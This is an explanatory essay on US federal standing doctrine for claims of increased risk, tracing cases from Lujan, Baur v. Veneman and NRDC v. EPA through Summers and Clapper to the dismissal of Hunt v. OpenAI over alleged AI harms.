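# Standing to sue over increased risk in US federal courts, and its application to AI accident and misuse claims

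## How a risk of harm first came to count as an injury, 1992–2004

Standing is the rule in United States law that determines who may bring a lawsuit. In the federal courts it comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits judges' power to "Cases" and "Controversies", and judges apply it before considering whether the defendant did anything wrong. People who have already suffered harm rarely have trouble showing standing. It is harder to show when the harm has not happened and may never happen, as with contaminated meat that may be on sale, a forest that may burn, or an AI system that someone may use to commit a crime. These plaintiffs often argue that the higher probability of harm is itself an injury, an argument known as increased-risk injury. The federal courts of appeals, called circuits, are one level below the Supreme Court and worked out many of the early answers, often in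 disputes about the environment and food. A ruling in one circuit does not bind the others.

### What a plaintiff has to show

The usual starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Wildlife groups had sued because the Interior Department had stopped requiring federal agencies to consult it about endangered species when funding projects abroad. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion for the Court set out three elements of standing that every plaintiff must establish. Injury in fact means harm that is concrete, particularized (personal to the plaintiff) and actual or imminent. Traceability means that the harm results from the defendant's conduct and not from the independent action of someone outside the case. Redressability means that a ruling for the plaintiff would probably prevent or repair the harm.

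The groups failed to show standing. Two of their members had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka, where American-backed projects threatened animal habitats. Both meant to return, but neither could say when. Scalia held that such "some day" intentions did not make an injury imminent. He conceded that imminence is an elastic concept but tied it to harm that is "certainly impending", a phrase defendants have quoted ever since.

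The injury requirement is based on the separation of powers. Courts resolve the disputes of particular people, while the President has the general duty to see that the government obeys the law. Congress therefore cannot waive the requirement. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue over a violation, but the Court held that a plaintiff still needed a concrete injury.

The plaintiff's burden of proof grows as the case proceeds. In the complaint, general allegations of injury may be enough, because the judge presumes the specific facts needed to support them. At summary judgment, where a judge can end a case without a trial, the plaintiff must produce affidavits or other evidence of specific facts. At trial, the plaintiff must prove any facts the defendant disputes.

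An organization can also sue on behalf of its members, which is called associational standing. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit restated the test: at least one member could sue alone, the suit fits the organization's purpose, and the members need not take part individually. The first condition matters most because it requires the court to apply the three elements of standing to an actual member.

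### Harm that waits on other people's choices

Scalia added that "much more is needed" when a plaintiff challenges how the government regulates, or fails to regulate, somebody else. The harm then depends on what that third party decides to do, so the plaintiff has to bring facts showing that the third party will choose the harmful course.

An earlier case, *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), shows how hard it can be to establish a risk of future harm, even for a plaintiff with a past injury. Police officers had stopped Adolph Lyons over a burned-out tail light. He said that he offered no resistance and that an officer choked him until he blacked out, damaging his larynx. He sought damages and an injunction (a court order) forbidding chokeholds unless the suspect appeared to threaten deadly force. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that he could not seek the injunction.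 The choking in 1976 gave him a claim for damages but did not show that he would be choked again. To show that, he would have had to allege that he would have another encounter with the police, and either that every Los Angeles officer always choked everyone he met or that the city had ordered or authorized such conduct. Otherwise, he would be choked again only if he resisted arrest or an officer broke the rules. His fear of being choked again was not enough, because the Court considered the reality of the threat, "not the plaintiff's subjective apprehensions".

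Justice Thurgood Marshall noted in his *Lyons* dissent that Los Angeles officers had applied chokeholds at least 975 times between February 1975 and July 1980, and that sixteen people had died after one since 1975. More deaths were foreseeable, but Marshall objected that nobody could ask a federal court to stop the practice because nobody could say who would die. The majority answered that a damages suit could test whether the practice was legal, and that state courts were free to apply looser rules of their own. This answer helps a survivor with a claim for money but does little for a person whose only complaint is the risk of future harm, and *Lyons* has been the standard obstacle for such plaintiffs.

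### A graver harm needs a smaller increase in risk

The D.C. Circuit provided a way around the obstacle in *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996). Beetles had killed stands of pine in Montana's Kootenai National Forest, leaving dead trees that could fuel wildfires. The Forest Service chose a plan that allowed the sale of 90 million board feet of timber. The plaintiffs, who included a lumber company, several towns and two nonprofit groups, wanted a plan that allowed 151 million, partly because it would leave less to burn. According to the Forest Service's own table, its plan would cut the acreage of high-risk fuel by 5.4%, compared with 14.2% under the plaintiffs' plan.

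The trial judge thought any effect on wildfires was "mere speculation", but Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the appeals court, disagreed. He reasoned that, short of arson, almost anything people do about a forest fire only changes its probability, and that the rule against speculative injuries could not exclude every harm of that kind. He stated what amounts to a sliding scale: the more drastic the injury, the smaller the added probability a plaintiff must show. Fire is destructive enough that a fairly modest increase in its probability suffices, at least for people nearby, and one member of the plaintiff groups camped and hiked in the drainage area that the plan covered.

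The idea resembles an expected-harm calculation, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, but Williams gave no formula and no minimum. He relied on the percentage of fuel removed, because he had no figure for the probability of fire. The Forest Service had used that percentage to gauge wildfire risk, and he was unwilling to call a difference trivial after the agency had spent so much effort measuring it. The plaintiffs were allowed to sue but lost, mostly on the merits.

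### Baur v. Veneman

Unlike the residents near the Kootenai, who could point to a particular forest, Michael Baur told the court little about himself beyond the fact that he ate meat. His case, the Second Circuit's *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), began in March 1998, when he petitioned the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the Food and Drug Administration to treat all "downed" cattle, animals too ill to stand or walk before slaughter, as adulterated food. USDA rules let such animals into the food supply if they passed a veterinary inspection after death. Baur was concerned about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle and typically leaves them unable to stand. People who eat infected beef can contract a human form of the disease, which has no cure. The USDA denied his petition in May 1999, and he sued.

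Baur had trouble showing a risk because nobody had ever found a case of BSE in the United States. By the time of the refusal, USDA had tested nearly 6,500 specimens from animals in 43 states without finding one. The government's lawyers argued that Baur would fall ill only if the disease entered the country, inspectors missed an infected animal, and he ate meat from that animal. The trial judge dismissed the case in July 2002. She added that if Baur's fear of the disease were an injury, any citizen could sue to make the government improve health or safety.

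On December 16, 2003, the appeals court revived the suit by two votes to one. Judge Chester Straub, writing for the majority, had an easier task than later courts because the government largely conceded that an increased risk of disease could be an injury in this kind of case, and it did not contest traceability or redressability. He still gave reasons for finding an injury. Other circuits had accepted increased risk in environmental suits, he reasoned, and harm from unsafe food is just as much a matter of probability. Congress had also passed the meat and food laws to reduce risks to the public, so a consumer exposed to such a risk suffers what Congress wanted to prevent. Straub limited the holding to food and drug safety suits, declining to decide whether increased risk is an injury in general or to suggest that his court would go that far.

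Straub then concluded that the injury was exposure to a sufficiently serious risk, and that "only the exposure must be imminent". This is the part of his reasoning that matters most for later cases. If the illness had to be imminent, Baur would lose, because many accidents would have to happen before his dinner gave him a fatal brain disease. Straub argued that under that rule almost nobody could sue over contaminated food, even if USDA abandoned its inspections, because the chance that any one shopper buys the bad package is always tiny.

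The parties in Baur's case agreed that beef tainted with BSE was dangerous, but disputed whether there was any in the country. In the earlier food and drug cases, the suspect product was already on the market and the dispute was over its danger. The trial judge had relied on that difference, but Straub saw no reason why it should matter which fact was in dispute. He took as true Baur's allegations that a form of BSE might already be present, that the available tests might miss it, and that USDA's rules let infected downed cattle reach consumers. On those allegations, Baur already faced the risk each time he ate beef. The reasoning is coherent, but it depends heavily on the word "exposure", which has to cover both eating tainted beef and buying beef in a market where some of it might be tainted.

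Straub required a "credible threat of harm" but refused to set a numerical threshold for the risk. He adopted the sliding scale from *Mountain States*, so for a disease that always kills, even a moderate increase in risk might be enough.

One was the government's own statements. USDA's food safety service had acknowledged that downed cattle were among the animals most likely to have BSE, and that if the disease were in the country, an infected animal could pass inspection and be slaughtered for human food. In January 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported that federal measures did not do enough to keep infected animals out or to detect them promptly. The government also had a study in its favor, in which Harvard researchers judged the United States "highly resistant" to BSE. Straub accepted that the study might prove persuasive in the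 end, but Baur had not yet had a chance to dispute it.

The risk to Baur also came from an established policy. He could be hurt even if inspectors followed the rules, because the rules permitted the sale of downed cattle, whereas Lyons could be hurt again only if someone broke the rules. Straub could cite *Lyons* itself for this distinction, since the Supreme Court had said there that an official order or authorization would have changed the analysis.

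### Judge Pooler's dissent

Judge Rosemary Pooler thought Baur should lose under *Lyons*. As she read it, Lyons lost because he was one of millions of residents, any of whom might be the next victim, and Baur was one of scores of millions of meat eaters. Baur's position was if anything weaker, because Lyons had been choked once, while Baur did not claim that anyone in the country had yet eaten infected beef. She thought the government's statements did not help him, because Los Angeles had also recognized that chokeholds were a problem and suspended most of them, and Lyons still lost. The possibility of death did not change her view, just as it had not changed the result in *Lyons*. She distinguished the environmental cases that the majority cited because they involved people who lived near an identifiable hazard and often had measurements. In one, farmers had a government engineer's estimate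 that the salt standard for their water would be violated in 41% of the next 71 years.

The majority replied mainly that those measurements came from cases at summary judgment or after a trial, while Baur had only filed a complaint. USDA could demand proof of the risk later. Demanding it at once would, in the majority's view, turn the question of standing into the question of who was right, since Baur and USDA disagreed about the size of the risk. Straub asked what number would satisfy the dissent, and offered 0.00011%, or about one chance in 900,000, as an example. Pooler answered in a footnote that it would not be enough, and that allowing a suit on such odds would be like letting any citizen sue NASA for failing to stop meteorites. She also pointed out that Baur had offered no number.

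The point about timing answers the complaint about the missing number, but not Pooler's other complaint, that even if all of Baur's allegations were true, he would be no worse off than any other American who eats beef. The majority replied, with support from Supreme Court decisions, that an injury may be widely shared so long as it is concrete for each person who suffers it. This seems right for a disease, which people catch individually. *Lyons* is a harder problem for the majority. The Supreme Court did discuss official policy there, as Straub said, but it also said, consistent with Pooler's reading, that the "odds" of a second choking were too low to support a federal case.

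### The first American case

The factual dispute changed a week after the ruling. The CDC's *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy in a Dairy Cow* records that USDA made a preliminary diagnosis of BSE in a dairy cow in Washington state on December 23, 2003, and that a laboratory in England confirmed it two days later. A USDA chronology (2003) shows that the downed cow had arrived at the slaughter plant on December 9, while the appeal was pending, and that her condition was attributed to a complication of calving. Ann Veneman, the Secretary of Agriculture and the defendant in Baur's suit, announced the finding and called the risk to human health "minimal", according to PBS NewsHour's *Suspected Case of Mad Cow Disease Found in U.S* (2003).

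The cow confirmed Baur's allegation that an infected animal could reach an American slaughterhouse looking merely lame, but she did not show that he or anyone else had eaten infected tissue. CIDRAP's *Cow with BSE older than previously thought* reports that her brain and spinal cord never entered the food supply. The surveillance program also caught her. The second case gives more support to Baur's doubts about testing. Berlowitz (2006), in *Food Safety vs. Promotion of Industry*, recounts that a test on an American-born cow came back inconclusive in November 2004, and that USDA identified the disease only in June 2005, after its own inspector general had recommended a retest. By then USDA had issued a series of new rules in response to the first cow.

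### Shain v. Veneman

Seven months after *Baur*, the Eighth Circuit reached a different result in *Shain v. Veneman* (2004), a suit against the same Secretary. Kinross, Iowa, had built two sewage lagoons on a 100-year flood plain and expected USDA to pay part of the cost. Robert Shain owned farmland somewhere between 1,000 feet and half a mile downstream, and James Sheetz farmed rented land next to the lagoons. They argued that in a flood the lagoons' embankments would push water onto their fields. They said such a flood was bound to come eventually, and that "imminent" should mean certain to happen, even if not soon.

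Judge Kermit Bye, writing for a unanimous panel, held that the risk was too speculative. It was uncertain whether the flood would come while the two men still owned or occupied the land, and he questioned whether anyone in the courtroom would live to see it. The complaint also left open whether the displaced water would flow toward their fields, reach them, and add to the damage the flood would have done anyway.

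The second ground is much stronger. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so the chance of at least one in thirty years is about 26%, which is hardly remote over a farmer's working life. But the lagoons could only make a flood worse, not cause one, and the plaintiffs had said almost nothing about how much worse.

Bye used the same reasoning to distinguish *Mountain States*. There, he wrote, the government's choice had raised the chance that a fire would start, whereas the lagoons could only aggravate a natural disaster that arose on its own. This distinction is less clear than he suggested, because according to the Forest Service's own report, lightning had caused most of the wildfires, and dead trees do not attract lightning. They feed a fire once it starts, much as an embankment diverts a flood. *Mountain States* did have an official comparison showing that the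 choice made a measurable difference, which *Shain* lacked.

Bye did not discuss *Baur* and believed that his ruling fitted the other circuits' case law, but the D.C. Circuit later placed the two decisions on opposite sides of a circuit split. The decisions differ mostly because the two courts looked at different events. Bye asked when the flood would come. Had he asked about the added risk itself, as Straub did, the farmers could have replied that they had borne it, whatever its size, since the lagoons began operating in March 2003. Severity may also explain some of the difference, because a flooded field is less serious than a fatal brain disease. Procedure does not explain it, since both suits ended in the trial court on a motion to dismiss. Closeness to the hazard does not either, since Shain and Sheetz lost even though they were the kind of identifiable neighbors Pooler had found lacking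 in Baur's case.

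## Putting numbers on risk, and the Supreme Court's refusal in Summers, 2006–2009

Michael Baur never put a number on his risk, and the Second Circuit did not require one. In 2006, both sides offered numerical estimates of risk in a case before the D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the challenges to federal regulations. The court dismissed the case in March but found standing in August, relying on the same scientific model both times.

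### One risk, two results

Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil to kill pests before planting. The gas damages the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, developed countries had to stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the member countries agreed were critical. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule allowing 16.8 million pounds of new supply for those uses in 2005. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) argued that EPA should have subtracted existing stockpiles from that amount, and that the excess would raise its members' risk of cancer.

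NRDC's expert expected the new supply to cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts. Judge Raymond Randolph doubted the method but took the figures as given, and assumed that every case would occur in the United States. The model covered 145 years and the country had about 293 million people, so for deaths he calculated:

10 ÷ (293,000,000 × 145) ≈ 1 in 4.2 billion per person per year

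For NRDC's 490,274 members, assuming each is exposed to the sun for another hundred years, that comes to about one-hundredth of a death. In March the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case, holding that a plaintiff needs at least a "non-trivial" chance of injury. Randolph also rejected NRDC's argument, drawn partly from *Baur*, that any increase in risk is an injury. He reasoned that if a person's yearly chance of harm doubles from 1 in 100 billion to 2 in 100 billion, it is still trivial.

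EPA had won, but it disagreed with the court's arithmetic. Chet Thompson, then the agency's deputy general counsel, explained why at a seminar whose transcript appears in Leiter's *Risky Business* (2008). EPA had been prepared to concede standing, which an industry group had disputed, and it felt a legal responsibility to tell the court about the mistake. Its expert, who had built the model, advised the judges to use the risk over a lifetime instead of a single year.

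In August Randolph withdrew his first opinion. The lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule was about 1 in 200,000 by the industry's estimate and 1 in 129,000 by EPA's, and the D.C. Circuit held that either was enough. It added that "two to four" of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule. The division is simple:

490,274 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 2.5

490,274 ÷ 129,000 ≈ 3.8

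If NRDC members' risks are independent, the probability that at least one member gets such a cancer is about 91% using the industry's figure and 98% using EPA's. NRDC then lost on the merits because its argument depended on later decisions by the treaty's parties, which the court held were not law that an American court could enforce.

The risk had hardly changed between March and August. A footnote in the March opinion gave the chance of nonfatal skin cancer as 1 in 21 million "over the next 145 years", but that is the yearly figure. Over the whole period, 2,000 cases among 293 million people is about 1 in 146,500, which falls between the two estimates that the court accepted in August. The error has misled later readers. Sturkie and Logan's *Further Developments in the D.C. Circuit's Article III Standing Analysis* (2008) treats 1 in 21 million and 1 in 200,000 as two lifetime risks, the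 first too small for standing and the second large enough, with risks in between open to argument. But the court gave opposite answers about nearly the same risk, so the two rulings do not establish a range in which a threshold must lie. Randolph had also switched from deaths to nonfatal cancers. The lifetime risk of death was about 1 in 29 million, and nobody knows whether that would have been enough for standing.

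In the August opinion, Randolph declined to decide whether any scientifically demonstrable increase in the threat of death or serious illness is an injury, the point on which he thought *Baur* and *Shain* conflicted. He also declined to say whether courts should use numbers at all, but trial judges in Washington used his numbers anyway. Sturkie and Logan recount that one judge found standing over drilling near a national preserve because the yearly risk of fire was 1 in 10,000 per well, which he compared with the 1 in 200,000 from NRDC's case. That comparison sets the yearly risk from one well against the lifetime risk to one person, and neither figure gives the chance that a fire would harm a particular plaintiff.

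### The two-part test

In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), the D.C. Circuit tried to turn these rulings into a test. The case concerned a rule requiring new cars to warn drivers about underinflated tires. Congress had ordered the rule after a series of fatal blowouts. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, thought the agency's version was too weak, partly because a tire could lose a quarter of its recommended pressure before the warning light came on. The group claimed that a stricter rule would prevent crash injuries to several hundred Americans a year.

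Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, agreed that a car crash is a concrete and particularized injury, however many people have one. But he had difficulty finding the injury imminent, because nobody could say which of 300 million people would crash, or when, and the odds for any one of them were remote. The size of the organization did not help, since each of the 130,000 claims was still remote. He worried that virtually anyone could sue over virtually any rule, because almost every regulation leaves people at slightly more risk than some alternative would.

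Left to himself, Kavanaugh might have ended the case there, but *Mountain States* and the NRDC ruling bound him. He read them as allowing a suit over increased risk only if it meets two conditions:

- The defendant's action substantially increases the risk of harm.
- The probability of harm, with that increase included, is itself substantial.

Each condition excludes some cases that meet the other. When a tiny risk doubles, the increase may be substantial, but the resulting risk is still too small. A person who already faces a 30% chance of harm has a substantial risk, but fails the first condition if the new rule adds only a thousandth of a percentage point. Kavanaugh gave no numbers for either condition, but he called for "a very strict understanding" of what counts as substantial.

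NRDC would probably have failed this test. Few people would call 1 in 129,000 a substantial probability. The risk seems substantial only when multiplied by half a million members, and Kavanaugh had just refused to do that kind of multiplication for Public Citizen.

When the court asked for more evidence, Public Citizen hired a statistician. He estimated that the agency's choice of pressure threshold raised each member's lifetime risk of death by roughly 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 12,000, which amounts to between two and eleven deaths among 130,000 members. These risks were higher than NRDC's, and the harm was more severe.

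Public Citizen lost again in the D.C. Circuit's second *Public Citizen* ruling (2008) because the court found its estimates unreliable, not because it held that the risk was too small. The statistician had included recalled tires, which usually fail because of defects rather than low pressure. He had also counted the 58% of cars in which the stricter threshold would trigger an earlier warning but ignored the 39% in which the warning would come later. A separate claim, about replacement tires that the monitors might not work with, failed because Public Citizen had measured the rule against the wrong alternative. It had told the agency that a published list of compatible tires would be acceptable, but gave the court no estimate of how much safety such a list would add. A plaintiff under this test therefore has to measure the difference in risk between what the defendant did and what the plaintiff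 says it should have done, which is harder than showing that a product is dangerous.

All three judges were unhappy with the test they were applying. Judge David Sentelle wrote separately that the court should abandon "this idea of probabilistic harm" because a long argument over tire data was work for agencies and congressional committees. Kavanaugh and Randolph said they would agree with him if they were bound only by the Supreme Court's decisions.

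Another panel of the same court gave plaintiffs an easier way to establish standing. Four days after the 2007 ruling, it let NRDC challenge pollution rules for plywood plants because members had cut back their time outdoors. Amanda Leiter, a law professor who had worked on NRDC's briefs, pointed to this decision and doubted that the two cases were really different, since people who face a higher risk can usually say that they have changed their habits. She slightly overstates the point, because a change of habits helps only if the risk is large enough to justify it. In his withdrawn opinion, Randolph had refused to count extra precautions against the sun because he thought them irrational given the odds.

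A later food case failed the test at the complaint stage. Under the older poultry inspection systems, government inspectors on the line examined every carcass by sight, touch and smell, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Food & Water Watch v. Vilsack* (2015). A new USDA system gave much of the sorting to the plants' own employees, and a consumer group sued, alleging that more contaminated poultry would reach shoppers. The trial judge called the claims of increased risk "unsupported and overblown" and noted that USDA expected fewer illnesses, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation at Iowa State University. The appeals court thought she had demanded too much evidence too early. It still ruled against the group because the complaint did not plausibly allege that the new system substantially increased the risk of unwholesome poultry, according to Justia's summary of the decision.

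The Second Circuit had been more lenient in *Baur*, leaving the size of the risk to be considered later in the case, while the D.C. Circuit required a plausible claim of a substantial increase in risk from the start. The facts also differed, because the government's own statements supported Baur's claim, while the agency in the poultry case predicted that safety would improve.

### Summers v. Earth Island Institute

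The Supreme Court had already addressed counting members before the poultry case, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). The dispute began with a 1992 law that required the Forest Service to give notice, take comments and allow appeals on certain projects. The Service exempted small fire-rehabilitation and timber-salvage projects by regulation. After a 2002 fire in California's Sequoia National Forest, it used the exemption to approve a sale of burned timber on 238 acres at a site called Burnt Ridge. Several environmental groups, including the Sierra Club, sued over both the sale and the regulation.

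The groups had standing at first because one member had visited Burnt Ridge repeatedly and planned to return, which the government conceded was enough. But the parties then settled the dispute over Burnt Ridge, and the groups wanted to keep challenging the regulation alone. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, held that they could not rely on an injury they had already settled. They needed a member threatened by another exempted project.

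Their best remaining affidavit came from Jim Bensman, who had visited more than 70 national forests and intended to visit others. Scalia found it too vague because Bensman did not state a firm plan to visit any particular site where the Service would use the exemption. Bensman named one forest with such projects but said only that he wanted to go there, like the "some day" intentions the Court had found insufficient in *Lujan*. The groups filed more detailed affidavits after the trial court's judgment, but Scalia refused to consider them.

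Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought it made no sense to require the groups to name a particular member and place. The groups had hundreds of thousands of members who regularly used the national forests, and the Service had applied the exemption thousands of times and planned to continue. It was practically certain that some member would soon walk into an affected area. Breyer compared this to knowing that snow will fall in New England this winter without knowing which towns will get it. He would have required only a realistic threat of harm to a member in the reasonably near future.

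Scalia replied that this would let an organization sue on a "statistical probability" that some of its members would be hurt, which "would make a mockery of our prior cases" (quoted in the ABA Journal's *Scalia Rejects Standing Based on Affidavit of Frequent Forest Visitor*). He accepted that Breyer might be right about the odds, and that one member probably did meet all the conditions. But he said the court still had to know who that member was, partly because it could not otherwise check an organization's claims about its members. The only exception he allowed was that an organization need not name the affected members if the challenged conduct affects all of its members.

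Justice Anthony Kennedy joined Scalia's opinion in full but added a concurrence. He wrote that losing the chance to comment on a project is an injury only if the loss damages a separate, concrete interest. He thought the case would look different if Congress had identified a concrete injury and given people a right to sue over it, but the 1992 law had created only a procedure. His concurrence suggests that legislation can help plaintiffs with a risk claim, as long as it protects them from a harm and doesn't just give them a right to be consulted.

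### Whether NRDC survives

NRDC's "two to four" cancers look very much like the statistical probability that Scalia rejected. Nobody could name the members who would fall ill, and the D.C. Circuit inferred from the size of the membership that some would. Bradley and Young (2024) say in a footnote to *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, that the D.C. Circuit accepted an argument similar to Breyer's.

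The main text of the same article gives a reason to distinguish *Summers* from *NRDC*. Bradley and Young separate uncertainty about who is subject to the defendant's conduct from uncertainty about whether a person subject to it will be harmed. They observe that courts tend to decide the two kinds of case differently, though judges rarely acknowledge the difference. *Summers* involved the first kind of uncertainty, because after the settlement no identified member was about to visit an affected site. NRDC's members all lived under the same ozone layer, so each of them was exposed, and the only doubt was who would get cancer. NRDC had also filed affidavits from particular members who spent a lot of time outdoors. Any of them could have sued alone and claimed a risk of 1 in 129,000.

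The distinction supports the result in NRDC's case but not all of the reasoning. In August 2006, Randolph reasoned that the individual risk was sufficient and that two to four members would develop cancer. *Summers* doesn't affect the first point but makes the second difficult to rely on. The second point might fit Scalia's exception for conduct that affects every member, but only if exposure to the risk counts as the injury, as the Second Circuit held in *Baur*. If the injury is the cancer, the rule harms only a few members, and nobody can name them. An organization in NRDC's position is therefore safer relying on one named member's own risk, but it must then persuade a court that a risk of 1 in 129,000 is substantial.

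Later courts have not settled the matter. The D.C. Circuit was still willing to consider claims of increased risk in the poultry case, six years after *Summers*, so it evidently did not think the Supreme Court had abolished them. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit went further, holding that groups of doctors opposed to abortion could challenge the approval of the abortion drug mifepristone, in part because some of their members would statistically be likely to treat women with complications. The doubt was largely about which doctors would meet such a patient, which makes the case closer to *Summers* than to NRDC's. The Supreme Court reaffirmed *Summers* in 2023, in a case about student loans. It reversed the Fifth Circuit in 2024, but in Bradley and Young's reading it did so on other grounds and did not need to consider the statistical argument.

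A 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision shows how much may depend on this. The court let the Florida NAACP, a civil rights organization, challenge a voter registration law. The court estimated that 200 of the group's members would be subject to the law and that it would wrongly block about 2% of applicants like them, which meant a 98% chance that at least one member would be turned away. The calculation is sound, because the chance that all 200 get through is 0.98 to the 200th power, or a little under 2%. After *Summers*, the same group would be wise to name in an affidavit a member who was about to register. That person's own risk would be about 2%, far higher than any NRDC member's.

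None of these decisions sets a minimum for an individual's risk, and Bradley and Young think courts should stop looking for one, because Article III does not supply it and judges are poorly placed to estimate probabilities. Whether a risk is large enough also depends on how one describes the injury. In NRDC's case, the same risk was trivial when measured per year but sufficient when measured over a lifetime. Bradley and Young predict that a fixed minimum would either become a phrase that every plaintiff copies into the complaint or require a small trial, with experts, before the real one. The second *Public Citizen* ruling is a fair example of such a trial. Other scholars have proposed minimums. One proposal would let anybody sue over an added lifetime risk of death or serious injury of at least one in a million, which would admit both NRDC's claim and Public Citizen's if their figures were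 sound.

Bradley and Young propose that judges apply the ordinary rules for complaints, which require a plaintiff to allege specific and plausible facts, and look to the statute or other law behind the claim to decide what counts as an injury. Judges would address remaining doubts about timing through the rules for granting injunctions and through ripeness, the doctrine that lets a court put off a case brought too early. Plaintiffs would then not have to contest expert evidence about risk at the start of a case, though a judge considering an injunction would still have to ask how likely the harm was. The proposals would also largely abolish imminence as a separate part of standing. Bradley and Young acknowledge that their proposals are partly inconsistent with what the Supreme Court has said, and a lower court could not drop the imminence requirement on its own.

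## From Clapper to the first rulings on AI, 2010–2026

Lower courts have to use the Supreme Court's wording for how likely a future harm must be. The Court has used several wordings since *Summers*, and a plaintiff's chances can depend on which one the judge picks.

### The Supreme Court's current tests

In *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), growers of conventional alfalfa challenged USDA's decision to deregulate alfalfa engineered to survive the weedkiller Roundup. Bees could carry the engineered gene into the growers' fields. The Court accepted this risk as an injury, partly because the growers would have to pay for testing and precautions even if the gene never arrived. A plaintiff can prove such costs without proving that the feared event will happen.

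The Supreme Court restricted standing based on the risk of future harm in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law authorizing surveillance of foreigners abroad, because they often spoke with people the government might target. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for five justices, held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Before anyone overheard these plaintiffs, the government would have to target their contacts, choose this law to do it, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and pick up a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. Alito refused to guess how officials and judges would use their discretion. Some plaintiffs had flown overseas to talk in person, but he held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending.

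In footnote 5 of *Clapper*, Alito conceded that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and he cited *Monsanto*. He left open whether this was a lower standard than "certainly impending" harm, because the plaintiffs met neither. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court stated in its main text that either can be enough.

*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) made standing based on a risk of future harm depend on the remedy sought. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, but had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to businesses. Justice Kavanaugh, who had written the D.C. Circuit's two-part test, held for five justices that the other 6,332 could not collect damages for the risk that a business would see the false flag. A sufficiently imminent and substantial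 risk can support an injunction, but damages require that the harm has happened or that the risk has caused some separate harm. Kavanaugh also wrote that an intangible injury must resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally recognized.

Justice Kavanaugh also wrote the unanimous opinion in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the mifepristone case. A plaintiff who wants an injunction must show a "sufficient likelihood" of future injury. The doctors who sued had not shown this, because the events linking the drug's approval to their own work were too speculative. The Court gave no figure for a "sufficient" likelihood, just as it had given none for a "substantial" risk.

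### Hunt v. OpenAI

In *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in Northern California dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity that included policy grievances unsuited to a federal court. The judge accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society but told the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii quoted that remark a year later in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), which contains a much fuller analysis. Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer and AI safety advocate living in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in May 2025 and represented himself. He wanted an injunction barring the company from offering its products in the state until it could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures. He relied on state law, mainly public nuisance and product liability, so he had no act of Congress that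 identified his injury. Justice Kennedy had suggested in *Summers* that such a statute might help.

Hunt's evidence consisted largely of warnings. He cited statements about the dangers of advanced AI by experts and industry leaders, including OpenAI's own, and alleged that the company had removed significant guardrails against misinformation in April 2025. He predicted harm to professional jobs, tourism, small businesses, infrastructure, elections and the Hawaiian language. He also said that Congress had failed to pass safety legislation and that he had tried unsuccessfully to get a state bill introduced. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, his article in Scientific American, endorsed a journalist's view that no level of government had a realistic plan for AI. That may be a good reason to want a court to act, but it makes the suit look like a substitute for legislation, and the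 standing rules exist to keep such suits out of court.

Otake dismissed the complaint on September 17, 2025. Hunt had alleged that jobs "could" face disruption, that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and that inequality had the "potential" to grow. On imminence, Otake emphasized these hedges and held that the harms depended on the kind of chain of possibilities that the Supreme Court had rejected in *Clapper*. She also found the economic and social harms too general to be concrete.

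The injury was not particularized either, because Hunt had not shown that AI would affect him differently from other residents. He argued that his expertise and years of advocacy set him apart, and he cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that he read as accepting this. Otake answered that federal standing is stricter than Hawaii's. She cited a 1988 Ninth Circuit ruling that dismissed a plaintiff's claimed "computer expertise" as irrelevant because standing depends on a personal stake in the outcome. Her requirement that the risk affect Hunt differently from his neighbors goes further than *Baur*, which allowed widely shared injuries. But Hunt had not described any concrete injury to himself, such as a job he might lose.

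On redressability, OpenAI pointed out that an order against it would leave other companies free to offer similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market and relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). In that case, the Supreme Court let a state challenge the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, even though American rules could only slow global warming. Otake distinguished the case because Congress had authorized the challenge, and a plaintiff with a procedural right created by statute does not have to meet the normal standard for redressability.

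That distinction is correct but incomplete. The Supreme Court also reasoned in *Massachusetts* that the "risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real", and that regulation would reduce it to some extent. Hunt could have argued that removing the largest provider would likewise reduce the risk to some extent. His difficulty is factual, because the risk might not fall at all if people in Hawaii switched to another chatbot, and he alleged nothing to show that they would not.

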